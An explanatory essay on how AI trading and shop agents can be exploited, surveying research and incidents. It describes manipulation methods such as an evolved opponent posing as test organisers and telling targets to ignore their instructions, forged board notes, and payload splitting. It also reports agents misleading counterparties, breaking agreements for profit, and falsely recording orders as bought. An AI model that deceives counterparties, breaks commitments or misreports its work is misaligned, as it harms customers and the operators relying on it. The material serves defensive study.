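The loss on the $300 and $650 contracts comes from a conflict between the agent's commitments. Other losses have different causes. If a haulier falsely says a bridge is closed and charges the freight company for a detour, the agent pays because of a false belief. If the agent sells $1,000 of late-delivery cover for $100 while putting the chance of a late load at 30 percent, it has made a single bad bargain.

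### An opponent that learns from its profits

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) built a program that learns to exploit a particular agent. They used four games in which two players exchange messages for at most ten turns in total. Neither player sees the other's private costs or values.

- **Bargaining:** The players divide 100 units. A deal costs each of them 30, and both get nothing if they don't agree.
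- **Auction:** Two bidders each value an item at 30 and submit one sealed bid. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid.
- **Trade:** A buyer who values a day's use of a computer chip at 80 bargains with a seller whose cost is 40.
- **Public project:** Each player gains 70 if their contributions add up to at least 100. Neither sees what the other has contributed, and both get their money back if the total falls short.

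The opponent is the language model GPT-5.2, and the search changes only its instructions:

1. Start with a small pool of instructions.
2. Write three variants of each.
3. Have the opponent play several games with each variant against the same target agent, and average its profit.
4. Keep the four most profitable variants and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for five rounds in all, then use the variant with the highest average profit.

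A full round tests 12 variants, so the whole search tests about 60. Nobody gives the program a description of an attack or checks its messages for deception. Wang and colleagues then evaluated the original and improved opponents in 20 new games each. The table gives average profits in the bargaining game.

| Target agent | Opponent before the search | Opponent after the search | Target after the search | Target with added rules |
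|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

A deal leaves 40 units to share after costs, so the original opponent got little more than an even split. After the search, the opponent took 95 of the 100 units from GPT-OSS-120B in all 20 games. GPT-OSS-120B received 5 units and paid its cost of 30, so it lost 25, although it would have lost nothing by refusing.

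GPT-5.2 did better as a target, mostly by walking away more often. Its average profit and the opponent's add up to 26 instead of 40, which implies about 13 of the 20 games ended in a deal. GPT-5.2 lost about 20 on average in those games. With so few games, the opponent's true average against GPT-5.2 could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 53.

The search also raised the opponent's profit against every target in the other three games. In the public project, GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 every time for something worth 70 to it. As the seller in the trade, it sold at an average price of about 20, half its cost. GPT-5.2 did not lose money on average in the trade, but it kept at most 3.25 of the 40 units the two sides could have shared.

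The opponent discovered several kinds of deceptive commitment. In the auction, one version bid 20 after suggesting that both sides keep their bids around 15. In the public project, another claimed that it could contribute no more than 20 and later raised this limit to 40. A third warned that the system reliably recorded only the first contribution, so the target should go first and pay at least 90. In the bargaining game, the opponent sometimes claimed that a display fault had swapped the two shares, so a target that accepted 5 would receive 95.

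Wang and colleagues report that the opponent relied mainly on negotiating tactics like these rather than on prompt injection. But in several of their example messages, the opponent imitates official notices from the people running the test and tells the target to ignore its earlier instructions, which makes the boundary between the two less clear.

The targets lost because they held false beliefs about the rules and made bad individual bargains. The experiment tested repeated play, not joint inconsistency, since each game had its own payoff and no deal in one game conflicted with a deal in another. But the opponent's instructions preserved what had worked in earlier games, while the target started each game from scratch. An adversary would have the same advantage over the freight company's sessions.

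To strengthen the targets, Wang and colleagues collected each target's worst games and had its own model summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, which they added to its instructions. All six targets then made a profit in the bargaining game against the same opponent, though none came near the 20 units of an even split. Early tests against opponents that had searched again suggest the rules hold up in most cases, but a minority need further rounds of repair.

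Such rules work because an agent can see the mistake within one game by comparing a share of 5 with its cost of 30. In the session where an agent sells late-delivery cover for $300, no similar comparison would alert it to the problem.

### Bad bargains without a trained opponent

Language models accept fewer losing deals when the other side hasn't trained against them. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models over the quantity and total payment in a supply contract. With the weakest group of models, 19.2 percent of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle group and zero for the strongest.

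GPT-5.2 was among the stronger models in this study, yet it lost an average of 13 units per game to the opponent that had searched for its weaknesses. The two studies used different games, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a clean record against ordinary counterparties doesn't prove that a company's agent can withstand one that has practised on it.

Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models. For the freight company, such a check would block a $100 quote for late-delivery cover but pass the $300 and $650 quotes, because each of those covers the expected payout estimated in its own session.

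Their results also suggest how instructions could create conflicting commitments. The two sides divided the gains differently across negotiations, and 90 percent of the variation that the experiment's design could explain came from how patient the prompts told each side to be. If a company told one session to close quickly and another to hold out for a better price, the sessions might sell the same thing at different prices. An adversary could then buy from the hurried session and, if the company also bought, look for a patient session that paid more. Liang and Xu didn't test this because they studied single negotiations.

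### A shop whose customers compare notes

The opponents in these games dealt with the agent alone, but a shop's customers can also use concessions the agent has made to others. During the first phase of Project Vend, the office shop that sold tungsten cubes at a loss, customers talked the agent into issuing discount codes. Anthropic reports that many other people then used those discounts to lower prices the agent had already quoted them.

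Each concession is easy to defend. A shop may give one customer a discount as a favour, and matching the price a colleague got is ordinary courtesy. Suppose an item costs the shop $10 and sells for $13, or $9.75 with a 25 percent discount code. On ten sales, the shop makes $26.75 if one customer uses the code but loses $2.50 if all ten do.

This is the closest that Project Vend came to a conflict between commitments. Doing one customer a favour and treating all customers equally are each reasonable policies, but a shop with thin margins can't afford both. The shop's steepest loss came from deals that were bad on their own. The agent offered prices for metal cubes without doing any research, then bought a large number to sell for less than it had paid.

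The agent also did not stick to its own corrections. After an employee questioned the staff discount, it announced a plan to abolish discount codes but resumed offering them within days.

In the second phase, Anthropic gave the shop newer models and better tools. The agent could now see what each item had cost, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions also required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Prices rose and promised delivery times grew longer, but weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

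Anthropic also installed a second AI agent as the shop's manager, partly to stop the indiscriminate discounts. The manager refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A refund can lose the shop the whole price of a sale, which is more than a discount usually does, so a company that restricts one kind of concession also has to count the others. Anthropic notes that the manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots.

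In the second phase, one customer, an engineer, offered the shop what amounted to a bet by asking it to fix a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. The manager proposed a contract on 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. If the market price turned out higher, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if lower, the engineer would pay the shop. The manager dropped the plan when another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures, so nobody lost anything.

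The 65 cents was the midpoint of one supplier's range of 50 to 80 cents. In another conversation, the shop could easily have arrived at 70. Suppose it had guaranteed that price to a customer who wanted protection against a fall in prices. Each price would have looked like a fair estimate, but an adversary with both contracts would have gained 5 cents a pound, or $20, whatever onions cost in January.

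Employees also tried to buy gold bars from the shop below the market price. Anyone who succeeded could have resold the gold at once for a nearly certain profit. But each such sale would have been a bad bargain on its own, and a manager could have spotted the mistake by looking up the price of gold.

Other customers manipulated the agent's beliefs. During a vote on a name for the manager, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name. The agent accepted this and then announced that a member of staff had become the shop's actual chief executive, and the organisers had to take back control.

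Anthropic then handed the shop over to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who tested the set-ups from both phases. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) summarises the newspaper's account. Nearly 70 journalists took part. They twice persuaded the agent to cut every price to zero, first by appealing to its "communist roots" and then by showing it forged notes of a board meeting that suspended the manager's authority.

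The agent also approved a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, which the shop gave away. It lost more than $1,000 overall. The appeal to communism led the agent to make bad deals, and the forged notes worked by giving it a false belief. Neither tactic required the agent's commitments to conflict.

In the newsroom shop, the reporters dealt with one agent in a shared chat channel, so an argument that convinced it once lowered prices for everybody. Separate sessions would have confined that concession to one customer. A shared record can stop the freight agent from promising the same dock three times, but it can also carry a bad concession from one session to the next.

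The agents have since become harder to fool. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test by about 25 journalists at Fortune magazine. They asked Vendo, an agent from Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, to obtain supplies for a conference. One editor forged a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff and presented an order as officially approved, but Vendo rejected it.

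Vendo struggled more with the number of requests. Faced with dozens at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, said the agent does well with a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred in parallel.

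Vendo's false belief came from its own notes, not from a lie. At the freight company, a false entry reading "truck booked" would mislead every session that consulted the record. An adversary might cause such errors on purpose by flooding the agent with requests, although nobody in the Fortune test appears to have tried this.

### Refunds and other small concessions

Customer-service agents give money away in smaller amounts, through refunds, rebookings and corrections to bills. Researchers wrote 100 scripts in which a customer tries to talk an agent into a concession it has no authority to make, and tested them on five widely used models across ten kinds of service. Airline support was the easiest to exploit. The most consistently effective technique was payload splitting, in which a customer breaks a manipulative instruction into pieces that each look harmless.

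The parts of a customer's message resemble jointly inconsistent commitments, since each one passes inspection and only the combination does damage, but they are not promises by the agent. The result is a single bad bargain, an unauthorised concession that a reviewer could find by reading the whole conversation.

Small concessions can still add up. Refunding a $30 fee to a customer who complains politely may be good business, but if the freight agent does this for every such customer, an adversary with 200 accounts could collect $6,000. Each refund would be reasonable on its own, so a reviewer would have to look at the total to notice the problem.

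### Honesty and credulity

Many of these losses began with a claim that the agent should have doubted. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, measured how readily models mislead and trust each other without special instructions to do so. Five models each bargained with copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. For up to six rounds, the buyer and the seller each sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

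Each side had a limit, which was the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept. In some trials, one side knew both limits, while the other knew only its own and a range for its opponent's. GPT-5.2 then read the transcripts and scored both sides from 0 to 4.

The better-informed side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In one trial, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. The less-informed side averaged between 2.2 and 2.7 for credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. Other models that judged the same transcripts ranked the results in much the same order but gave different scores, so the scores are more useful for comparing results than as absolute measures.

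The misleading claims brought no advantage. With all five models, the side that knew less got the better price. It often opened with an offer beyond its opponent's true limit, while the informed side opened more modestly and conceded more. The informed side still traded within its own limit, so it did not lose money. Each trial involved a single deal, so no commitments could conflict.

The same softness could create a conflict if a company's agent both buys and sells. Suppose the freight company lets its buying sessions pay up to $1,100 for a truck on Friday and its selling sessions hire out a spare truck for as little as $800. An adversary bargains with one session of each kind, and each session knows the worst price the adversary would accept.

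In the experiment, informed sellers using Claude Sonnet 4.6 settled on average about 29 percent of the way from the lower limit to the higher one, and informed buyers about 68 percent of the way. At those averages, the adversary would hire the truck from the company for $887 and hire it back to the company for $1,004, gaining $117. Both prices are within the company's limits, and both sessions could report a successful negotiation. The company could prevent this by giving its buying and selling sessions the same value for a truck.

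Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its bargaining profit. It got better deals but became less honest. A company that trained its freight agent this way might get better prices and then face claims over misleading statements, as Air Canada did over its chatbot. When both the buyer and the seller were trained this way, the results favoured the seller and the total gains from trade fell.

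### Agents that break their own agreements

An agent can also cause a loss by breaking a promise it could have kept. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), models negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language and then carry it out in a simulation that does not enforce it. The customer pays and the supplier produces in alternating weeks, while prices, spoilage and delivery losses vary at random.

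When the other side cooperated, the agents broke the agreement for extra profit in 16 to 90 percent of runs. Making the contracts easier to keep didn't stop them. Direct instructions not to break agreements, or incentives against doing so, cut the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but the agents earned considerably less.

These breaches hurt the counterparty first, and they came from a choice, not from any of the three causes of loss. But an adversary could use the habit to create a conflict between commitments. Suppose it books the freight company's only free dock for $200, and the company owes $400 if it fails to provide the slot. The adversary then offers $350 for the same slot from another account. A session that considers only the higher price cancels the first booking, refunds the $200 and pays the $400. The adversary gets the slot and gains $50, instead of paying $200.

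Sajja and colleagues also found that, under high uncertainty, the models often agreed to contracts they couldn't reliably fulfil, a failure closer to joint inconsistency. In one such setting, only 3 of 9 model pairings negotiated contracts that benefited both sides, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better than the models. For example, a supplier might promise to deliver 100 meals every week and never to substitute an ingredient. It can keep both promises in a normal week but not after losing half its stock. A clause for bad weeks would resolve the conflict, but the models included such clauses only when the prompt told them to.

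In the game studied in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two players cross a small board and must pay a chip of the right colour for each square they enter. One has mostly red chips and the other mostly blue, so they can promise to pay for some of each other's moves. A promise can fail because the player who made it refuses to pay or has run out of the right colour.

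Wyse and colleagues count both cases as broken promises. Shortages should be rare, because each player starts with 16 chips and the shortest route takes only six moves. Broken promises therefore probably result more from choices or oversights than from promises that the players couldn't keep together. A test of over-promising would need to give the players fewer chips than they could promise.

The players cooperated more successfully when they could negotiate enforceable contracts before the game. One version transfers the promised chips automatically and reduces a player's score to zero if the player can't supply a promised chip. This gives players a strong reason to count their chips before promising them.

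### Dealing with the same adversary again

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested whether agents can learn to recognise an adversary from earlier deals. Five parties negotiate over a series of projects. A deal needs four of the five votes, and one party secretly wants every negotiation to fail. After each game, the agents score how far they trust one another. Only these scores, not the transcripts, carry over to the next game.

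The agents identified the saboteur within a few games but often failed to use what they had learned. Trust scores raised the rate of agreement by as much as 23 percentage points, but only when the instructions explained how to use them. The harm in this experiment was missed agreements. By the later games, the agents no longer held a false belief about the saboteur, and no promises conflicted.

In the same study, agents in games without trust scores sometimes accepted single deals that were worse for them than having no agreement. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the rate of such agreements was 67.8 percent when it answered without reasoning and 14.7 percent when it reasoned first.

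A trust score for each customer would help the freight company only if every session had instructions for handling a low score, such as asking for payment in advance. The saboteur kept the same identity throughout, but an adversary who opened a new account for each deal would start each time with a clean score.

None of these experiments has one counterparty deal with several sessions of the same agent and keep the combined profit. Wang and colleagues' search could be adapted to test this, because it requires only a number to maximise. The opponent would hold several conversations with copies of the freight agent, and its score would be its total profit in the worst outcome, so it would not be rewarded for a lucky gamble. Buying only late-delivery cover would score -$300, while buying both contracts would score $50.

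## Making an agent's separate answers agree

Making an agent's prices consistent removes the conflicts that an adversary could exploit. Ordinary training does little to make them consistent, because it usually scores a language model on one answer at a time. Andrews and Sarkar point out that such rewards don't necessarily encourage a model to think through related questions.

### Why a perfect text predictor would still conflict

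Dragonevskiy argues that conflicts would remain even if the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict existing text, worked perfectly. Suppose half the texts about a northern port come from writers who expect it to freeze in January, and half from writers who don't. The first group writes formally 60 percent of the time and the second group 40 percent. A formal text therefore has a 60 percent chance of coming from someone who expects ice, and an informal text has a 40 percent chance.

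A perfect predictor of these texts would put the chance of ice at 0.6 when the question is formal and 0.4 when it is casual. If the freight agent traded $1,000 contracts at those prices, an adversary could buy one for $400 with a casual message, sell one for $600 with a formal message, and keep the $200 difference whatever the weather. The two stakes total $2,000, so the guaranteed profit is 10 cents per dollar staked.

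The prices are coherent within each style, since a formal question about the port staying open would get 0.4. A company that tested its agent in only one style would therefore miss the inconsistency. A larger model or more text wouldn't help, because both would bring the agent closer to the perfect predictor.

Style is evidence about who wrote a text, so the predictor may seem rational in responding to it. Dragonevskiy accepts that style is evidence, but replies that customers can word a question however they like, and that the wording gives the agent no information about the port. That may be too strong for honest customers, since someone who writes like a harbour pilot may know more about ice than most people. But the reply holds for adversaries, who can imitate a harbour pilot's style.

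The argument covers only text prediction. Companies train their models further to answer questions, which could narrow the gap or widen it.

### Conflicts within and between question formats

Dragonevskiy measured the conflicts in four small models, the 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and the 3 billion parameter SmolLM3. The models judged linked claims about real and invented things in three formats: a Russian yes-or-no question, an English true-or-false question and a Russian numbered choice. Dragonevskiy had decided beforehand to abandon the project if no model's median guaranteed profit reached 5 cents per dollar staked. The highest median was 2.4 cents, so the project failed by that rule.

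In a later analysis, Dragonevskiy compared each model's answers to the same claim in the yes-or-no and true-or-false formats and found much larger conflicts. The average guaranteed profit was 15.1 cents for the smallest Qwen model, 2.1 cents for the middle one, 6.4 cents for the largest and 7.0 cents for SmolLM3. The two-author argument predicts this pattern, but Dragonevskiy chose the comparison after seeing the data and doesn't present it as a test of the argument.

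The largest model's answers conflicted mostly on subjects it hadn't learned well. On pairs of opposite or reworded claims, the median amount an adversary could make was zero for capital cities and people's ages, but 43 cents for mountain heights and 48 cents for river lengths. The most an adversary can make from such a pair is 50 cents, when the model gives two contradictory answers with full confidence.

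Some apparent conflicts came from the way Dragonevskiy read the answers. In the first run, the label for one option was a Cyrillic letter that also begins the Russian word for "true". This reversed some answers, so Dragonevskiy discarded the run. The later analysis left out the numbered format because it agreed so poorly with the other two. A company could make similar mistakes when its software turns a model's output into a price, and comparing prices across formats would help reveal them.

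### Training against an adversary

Andrews proposed penalising a model during training by the profit an adversary could guarantee from its answers, including profit from different wordings of one question. Dragonevskiy tried this on the smallest Qwen model. In the control runs, the model learned only to answer factual questions. In the other runs, it also received a penalty equal to the largest profit an adversary could make by betting on a claim and its opposite, or on one claim in two formats.

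With the penalty, the median guaranteed profit from a claim and its opposite was 0.3 cents per dollar on claims that the model had not seen in training, compared with 33.1 cents in the control runs. But two of the four runs with the penalty had collapsed, and their answers to questions that required a chain of comparisons were no better than chance. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. In one, the model put every claim at 50 percent, and in the other it gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but bore little relation to the truth.

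*Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) warns that a model trained to mark where an object is in a video can learn to mark nothing at all if it is rewarded only for agreeing with itself. A freight agent that collapsed in the same way might charge $500 on every load for both late-delivery cover and the opposite cover, which pays if the load arrives on time. Those prices are coherent, but a haulier whose truck has broken down could profit by buying the late-delivery cover.

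Dragonevskiy then added an accuracy term, which penalised the squared gap between the model's probability and the truth on claims with known answers. Eight of the next ten runs remained stable, the minimum Dragonevskiy had set for success. The table gives the guaranteed profit per dollar staked, again on new claims. Its third row comes from a later experiment that removed only the adversary.

| Training of the smallest model | Claim and its opposite (median) | One claim in two formats (average) |
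|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.7 cents | 9.7 cents |
| Facts only | 28.2 cents | 11.6 cents |
| Facts and accuracy term | 11.8 cents | 13.7 cents |
| Facts, accuracy term and adversary | 0.15 cents | 4.1 cents |

The accuracy term alone more than halved the conflict between opposites but did not reduce the conflict between formats, which fell only when the adversary was present. This improvement did not measurably reduce accuracy. The model got 84.8 percent of new facts right, compared with 83.2 percent after training on facts alone. The remaining 4.1 cents is still more than an adversary makes per dollar on the $300 and $650 contracts.

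It is less clear how much the accuracy term contributed to the stability, because Dragonevskiy had also reduced the weight of the adversary's penalty and begun keeping the best saved version of each run. Four runs with the penalty at full weight also stayed accurate, so the lower weight was probably not essential.

Training a model only to be accurate doesn't reliably make it consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that negation conflicts increased by 46 percent.

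The results at 7 billion parameters were mixed. Conflict between opposites fell from 11.8 cents to zero, but conflict between formats fell only from 5.9 cents to 3.0, just short of the halving that Dragonevskiy had required. One of the four runs collapsed to 51 percent accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the standard for stability. Four later runs, which used either a weaker adversary or a stronger accuracy term, all stayed stable. This is encouraging but tentative, because each setting had only two runs.

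The method also halved the conflict between formats in Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from another family. When Dragonevskiy tested that model with a Russian phrase for "not" that was absent from its training, the guaranteed profit rose from almost nothing to 0.5 cents, compared with 12.6 cents for the control. The model had therefore learned mostly about negation and partly about the one phrase used in training.

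A company can't list every pair of related claims its customers might ask about, so Dragonevskiy also tested an adversary that had to find the pairs itself. The adversary, a small network, divided its stakes among eight pairs of claims, four logically linked and four decoys, without labels showing which were which. It learned to put 75 percent of its stakes on the linked pairs, up from about half, and the model it trained became about as consistent as in the earlier test.

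All of these models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the claims came from templates. Nobody has shown that the method works on a model as large as a freight company would probably use, or on requests that customers write in their own words.

### Correcting prices after the model has answered

A company that can't retrain its model can move the model's prices to the nearest coherent set before quoting them. For the three arrival contracts, the adjusted prices are the ones worked out earlier, about 0.413, 0.393 and 0.807.

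If "nearest" means the smallest total squared change, the correction reduces the total squared error whatever happens. For example, if the load arrives on Monday, the total squared error on the three prices falls from 0.5368 to 0.5363. This is because the coherent sets of prices form a convex region that contains every possible outcome, and moving to the nearest point of a convex region brings the prices closer to every point in it.

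Making an agent's answers agree doesn't guarantee that more of them will be correct. Suppose a claim is true, and the model gives it a probability of 0.90 in one wording and 0.05 in another. Replacing both with their average, 0.475, reduces the squared error but leaves two answers below 50 percent instead of one.

Dragonevskiy's results were mixed. On a model without any of the special training, a version of the correction that minimises the largest single change raised accuracy on pairs of opposite claims from 52.7 to 61.2 percent, but lowered it on claims asked in two formats by 3.3 percentage points, from about 50 percent.

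The correction also ignores which price was more accurate. Suppose the agent puts the chance of a late load at 40 percent and the chance of a load more than two hours late at 50 percent, which is impossible. The nearest coherent prices are 45 percent for both. If the true chances are 40 and 30 percent, the correction has replaced a correct price with a wrong one. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, use an election example with these numbers to argue that a correction should depend on the reasons behind each forecast.

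In one test, GPT-5.1 searched the web and forecast 1,587 questions about future events. For each question, the researchers generated related ones, such as its opposite or a stricter version, and had GPT-5.1 forecast those separately. They then compared several ways of making the answers agree.

| Correction | Change in squared error | Reduction in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest coherent set | 2.8 percent lower | 100 percent |
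| GPT-5.1 revises its own forecasts under stated rules | 4.0 percent higher | 100 percent |
| Smaller model trained to read the reasoning | 9.3 percent lower | 83 to 90 percent |
| Same training without the reasoning | 2.7 percent lower | 79 to 87 percent |

Most of the advantage of the smaller model, which has 35 billion parameters, came from the reasoning. When GPT-5.1 revised its forecasts using only the questions, its earlier probabilities and the rules, it made them consistent but worse. Since the trained model leaves some conflicts, a company could use it first and then move its prices to the nearest coherent set.

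Both methods need someone to specify how the questions are linked, and Yuan and colleagues found theirs too slow and expensive for large sets. Prices that the company corrects in different groups can also still conflict, as they can with the repair program that Paleka and colleagues built.

### Separate prices for buying and selling

A company can also tolerate some conflict between an agent's answers by keeping a bid-ask spread, which means selling each contract for more than it would pay to buy it. In the statistician Peter Walley's theory, summarised in *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2009), an agent states its highest buying price and lowest selling price, and may decline to trade at prices in between.

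An agent with such prices avoids a sure loss if and only if one coherent set of prices fits between them. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2018), in *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss*, state the general version, in which a single set of probabilities must make every trade on offer acceptable to the agent. The proof is the same as for coherent prices, except that the adversary's bets now average zero or less.

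For the three arrival contracts, a margin of $10 on either side of each price is too small. The adversary buys Monday for $410 and Tuesday for $390, sells the either-day contract for $810 and keeps $10. The sure profit disappears when the margin reaches $13.33, which is the guaranteed profit of 1.33 cents per dollar on a $1,000 contract. With a margin of $15, a coherent set of prices fits within the margins.

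| Contract | Company buys at | Company sells at | Coherent price in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $385 | $415 | $412 |
| Tuesday | $365 | $395 | $394 |
| Either day | $805 | $835 | $806 |

The adversary would now pay $810 for the two single-day contracts and receive $805.

These prices protect the company from a sure loss, but they are still not very good. Nobody should pay $835 for either-day cover when the two single-day contracts cost $810 together. A trader who wants to sell Monday cover to the company can also get more than its $385 price by selling it the either-day contract for $805 and buying Tuesday cover from it for $395. The trader keeps $410 and has the same obligation as a seller of Monday cover. If the right price for Monday cover is $400, the company loses $10 on average.

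The spread also turns customers away. Suppose 100 customers want Monday cover, and the most they would pay ranges evenly from $380 to $480. About 80 would buy at $400, but only 65 at $415. The 15 lost customers valued the cover at $7.50 above $400 on average, so the lost trades were worth about $112. A $30 margin would lose 30 customers and $450 of value, so doubling the margin quadruples the lost value. A company without competitors may not mind, because the customers who stay pay more. But if a rival with consistent prices charges $405, the company could lose nearly all of them.

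A wide spread between an agent's buying and selling prices doesn't protect it if those prices are too low or too high. Suppose the agent buys late-delivery cover at $100 and sells it at $400, and buys the opposite contract at $250 and sells it at $550. Each spread is $300 wide, yet an adversary can buy both contracts for $950 and collect $1,000 whether or not the delivery is late.

In financial markets, the spread is often large enough to cover a model's inconsistencies. *Arbitrage-Aware Probabilistic Multi-Step Forecasting of Implied Volatility Surfaces* (2026) describes a model that generates sets of option prices, which must satisfy many logical constraints. The repair needed at the worst point in a generated set averaged 15 percent of half the typical spread. The largest repair was 240 percent of that half-spread, so the spread would not have covered every case. Training penalized violations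 of the constraints, and without that penalty the repairs were two to five times as large.

Bookmakers rely on a similar margin. *Evaluating betting odds and free coupons using desirability* (Nakharutai, Caiado and Troffaes, 2019) gives an example with odds of 3/4 on a win, 13/5 on a draw and 16/5 on a loss. Bets on all three results that guarantee a return of £1 cost £1.087. But the bookmaker also gives new customers a free bet equal to their first stake, to use on another result. A customer can gain £2.24 whatever the result by betting £5 on a draw, the free £5 on a loss, and then another £10.29 on a win and £0.48 on a loss.

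If a freight company gave new customers a credit towards their first contract, the credit could cancel out the company's spread in the same way. An adversary could also open a new account to claim the credit again. The company therefore has to count discounts and credits as part of the price when it checks for a sure loss.

A spread can also make separate sessions refuse a sure gain. Suppose the agent values late-delivery cover at $300 and the opposite contract at $700, and will pay at most $285 for the first and $685 for the second. One trader offers the first for $290, and another offers the second for $690. Each session refuses, although the company could have bought both for $980 and collected $1,000.

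Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, used a similar pair of bets to argue that a perfectly rational agent has one exact probability for each event instead of a range. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, replied that an agent with a range can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. Elga later conceded in a correction that a cautious agent will accept both bets if it expects both offers and knows how it will respond to the second. The freight agent's sessions can't reason this way, because neither knows about the offer made to the other.

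## Limiting what separate sessions can commit to

Better prices don't prevent double booking of the warehouse dock, because every session that promised the dock had checked the calendar correctly. The company can prevent it by not letting any session commit the dock on its own. Separate software would check each promise against all the others before it becomes binding, so the agent wouldn't need to be any more consistent than before.

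### A shared record of reservations

The software keeps one record of everything the company has promised, and each sale goes through four steps:

1. A session requests a reservation, stating what it wants to promise, to whom, and the most the promise could cost.
2. The software checks that the stock is free and that the company's total possible loss stays within a limit. If so, it marks the stock as taken in the same operation.
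3. The session makes its offer, which lasts as long as the reservation, for example ten minutes.
4. If the customer accepts in time, the software confirms the sale, and only then is the company bound. Otherwise the reservation expires and the stock is free again.

Research on commitment protocols for software agents, much of it by the computer scientist Munindar Singh, suggests what each entry should contain. There, a commitment has four parts: who owes something, to whom, on what condition, and what they must then do. It can end in several ways, including when the company fulfils or cancels it, or when the customer releases the company from it. The record has to cover all of these endings, because the company can resell a dock that a customer has given up.

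Suppose five sessions are selling the same dock slot. Without the record, all five find it free and promise it to a customer. If every customer accepts, the company can serve only one and owes the other four $400 each, or $1,600 in total.

Two sessions that share a calendar can still double-book the dock. Session 2 may read the calendar after session 1 does but before session 1 has entered its booking, so both find the dock free. To prevent this, the check and the booking have to be a single operation that nothing can interrupt. Requests that arrive together then go through one after the other.

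| Time | Event | Dock afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Sessions 1 and 2 request the dock together, and the software handles session 1 first | Held for session 1 until 9:10 |
| 9:04 | Session 3 requests the dock, and the software refuses | Held for session 1 until 9:10 |
| 9:10 | Session 1's customer hasn't replied | Free |
| 9:11 | Session 4 requests the dock | Held for session 4 until 9:21 |
| 9:15 | The customers of sessions 1 and 4 accept at the same moment | Sold to session 4's customer |
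| 9:16 | Session 5 requests the dock, and the software refuses | Sold to session 4's customer |

At 9:15, only session 4 has a valid reservation, so it doesn't matter whose acceptance arrives first. Session 1 has to tell its customer that the offer has lapsed. To avoid a dispute, the original offer should have stated that it ended at 9:10 and that no sale was binding until the company confirmed it.

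The software also has to recognise repeated requests. Otherwise, if a confirmation gets lost and the session asks again, it might reserve a second dock. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar flaw in a draft for the Machine Payments Protocol, a standard for payments by AI agents. The server records a customer's spending before it replies, so if the reply is lost and the request is retried, the same spending can be counted twice. The paper proposes giving each request a permanent identifier and storing the result with it.

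The check can be fast. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, built a program that lets each payment authorisation through only once. In simulations with 10,000 transactions per second, the check took about 3.8 milliseconds on average. Because old entries expire, the program's storage needs depend on how many authorisations are active at once, not on the total it has handled.

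The program stopped every attempt to reuse an authorisation. A version without the extra checks stopped none, but that comparison isn't very informative because the simpler version couldn't detect repeats. The timing suggests that a freight customer wouldn't notice the delay.

### Limits on total loss

The record can also limit a gamble that is only partly visible to any one session, such as the fifty contracts on one ferry. If each contract could lose $700 and the limit on losses from any one sailing were $10,000, the software would approve 14 contracts and refuse the next.

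The same limit would do little against an adversary who buys both late-delivery contracts.

| Company's position | Load arrives late | Load arrives on time |
|---|---|---|
| After selling late-delivery cover for $300 | loss of $700 | gain of $300 |
| After also selling the opposite contract for $650 | loss of $50 | loss of $50 |

The second sale reduces the largest possible loss from $700 to $50, so a rule based only on the largest loss would favour it. An adversary could buy pair after pair and take more than $9,000 before reaching the limit.

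The software therefore has to check the best outcome as well as the worst, and refuse any sale that guarantees the company a loss. It could also give the session a minimum price. After selling the first contract for $300, the company avoids a sure loss if it charges at least $700 for the second.

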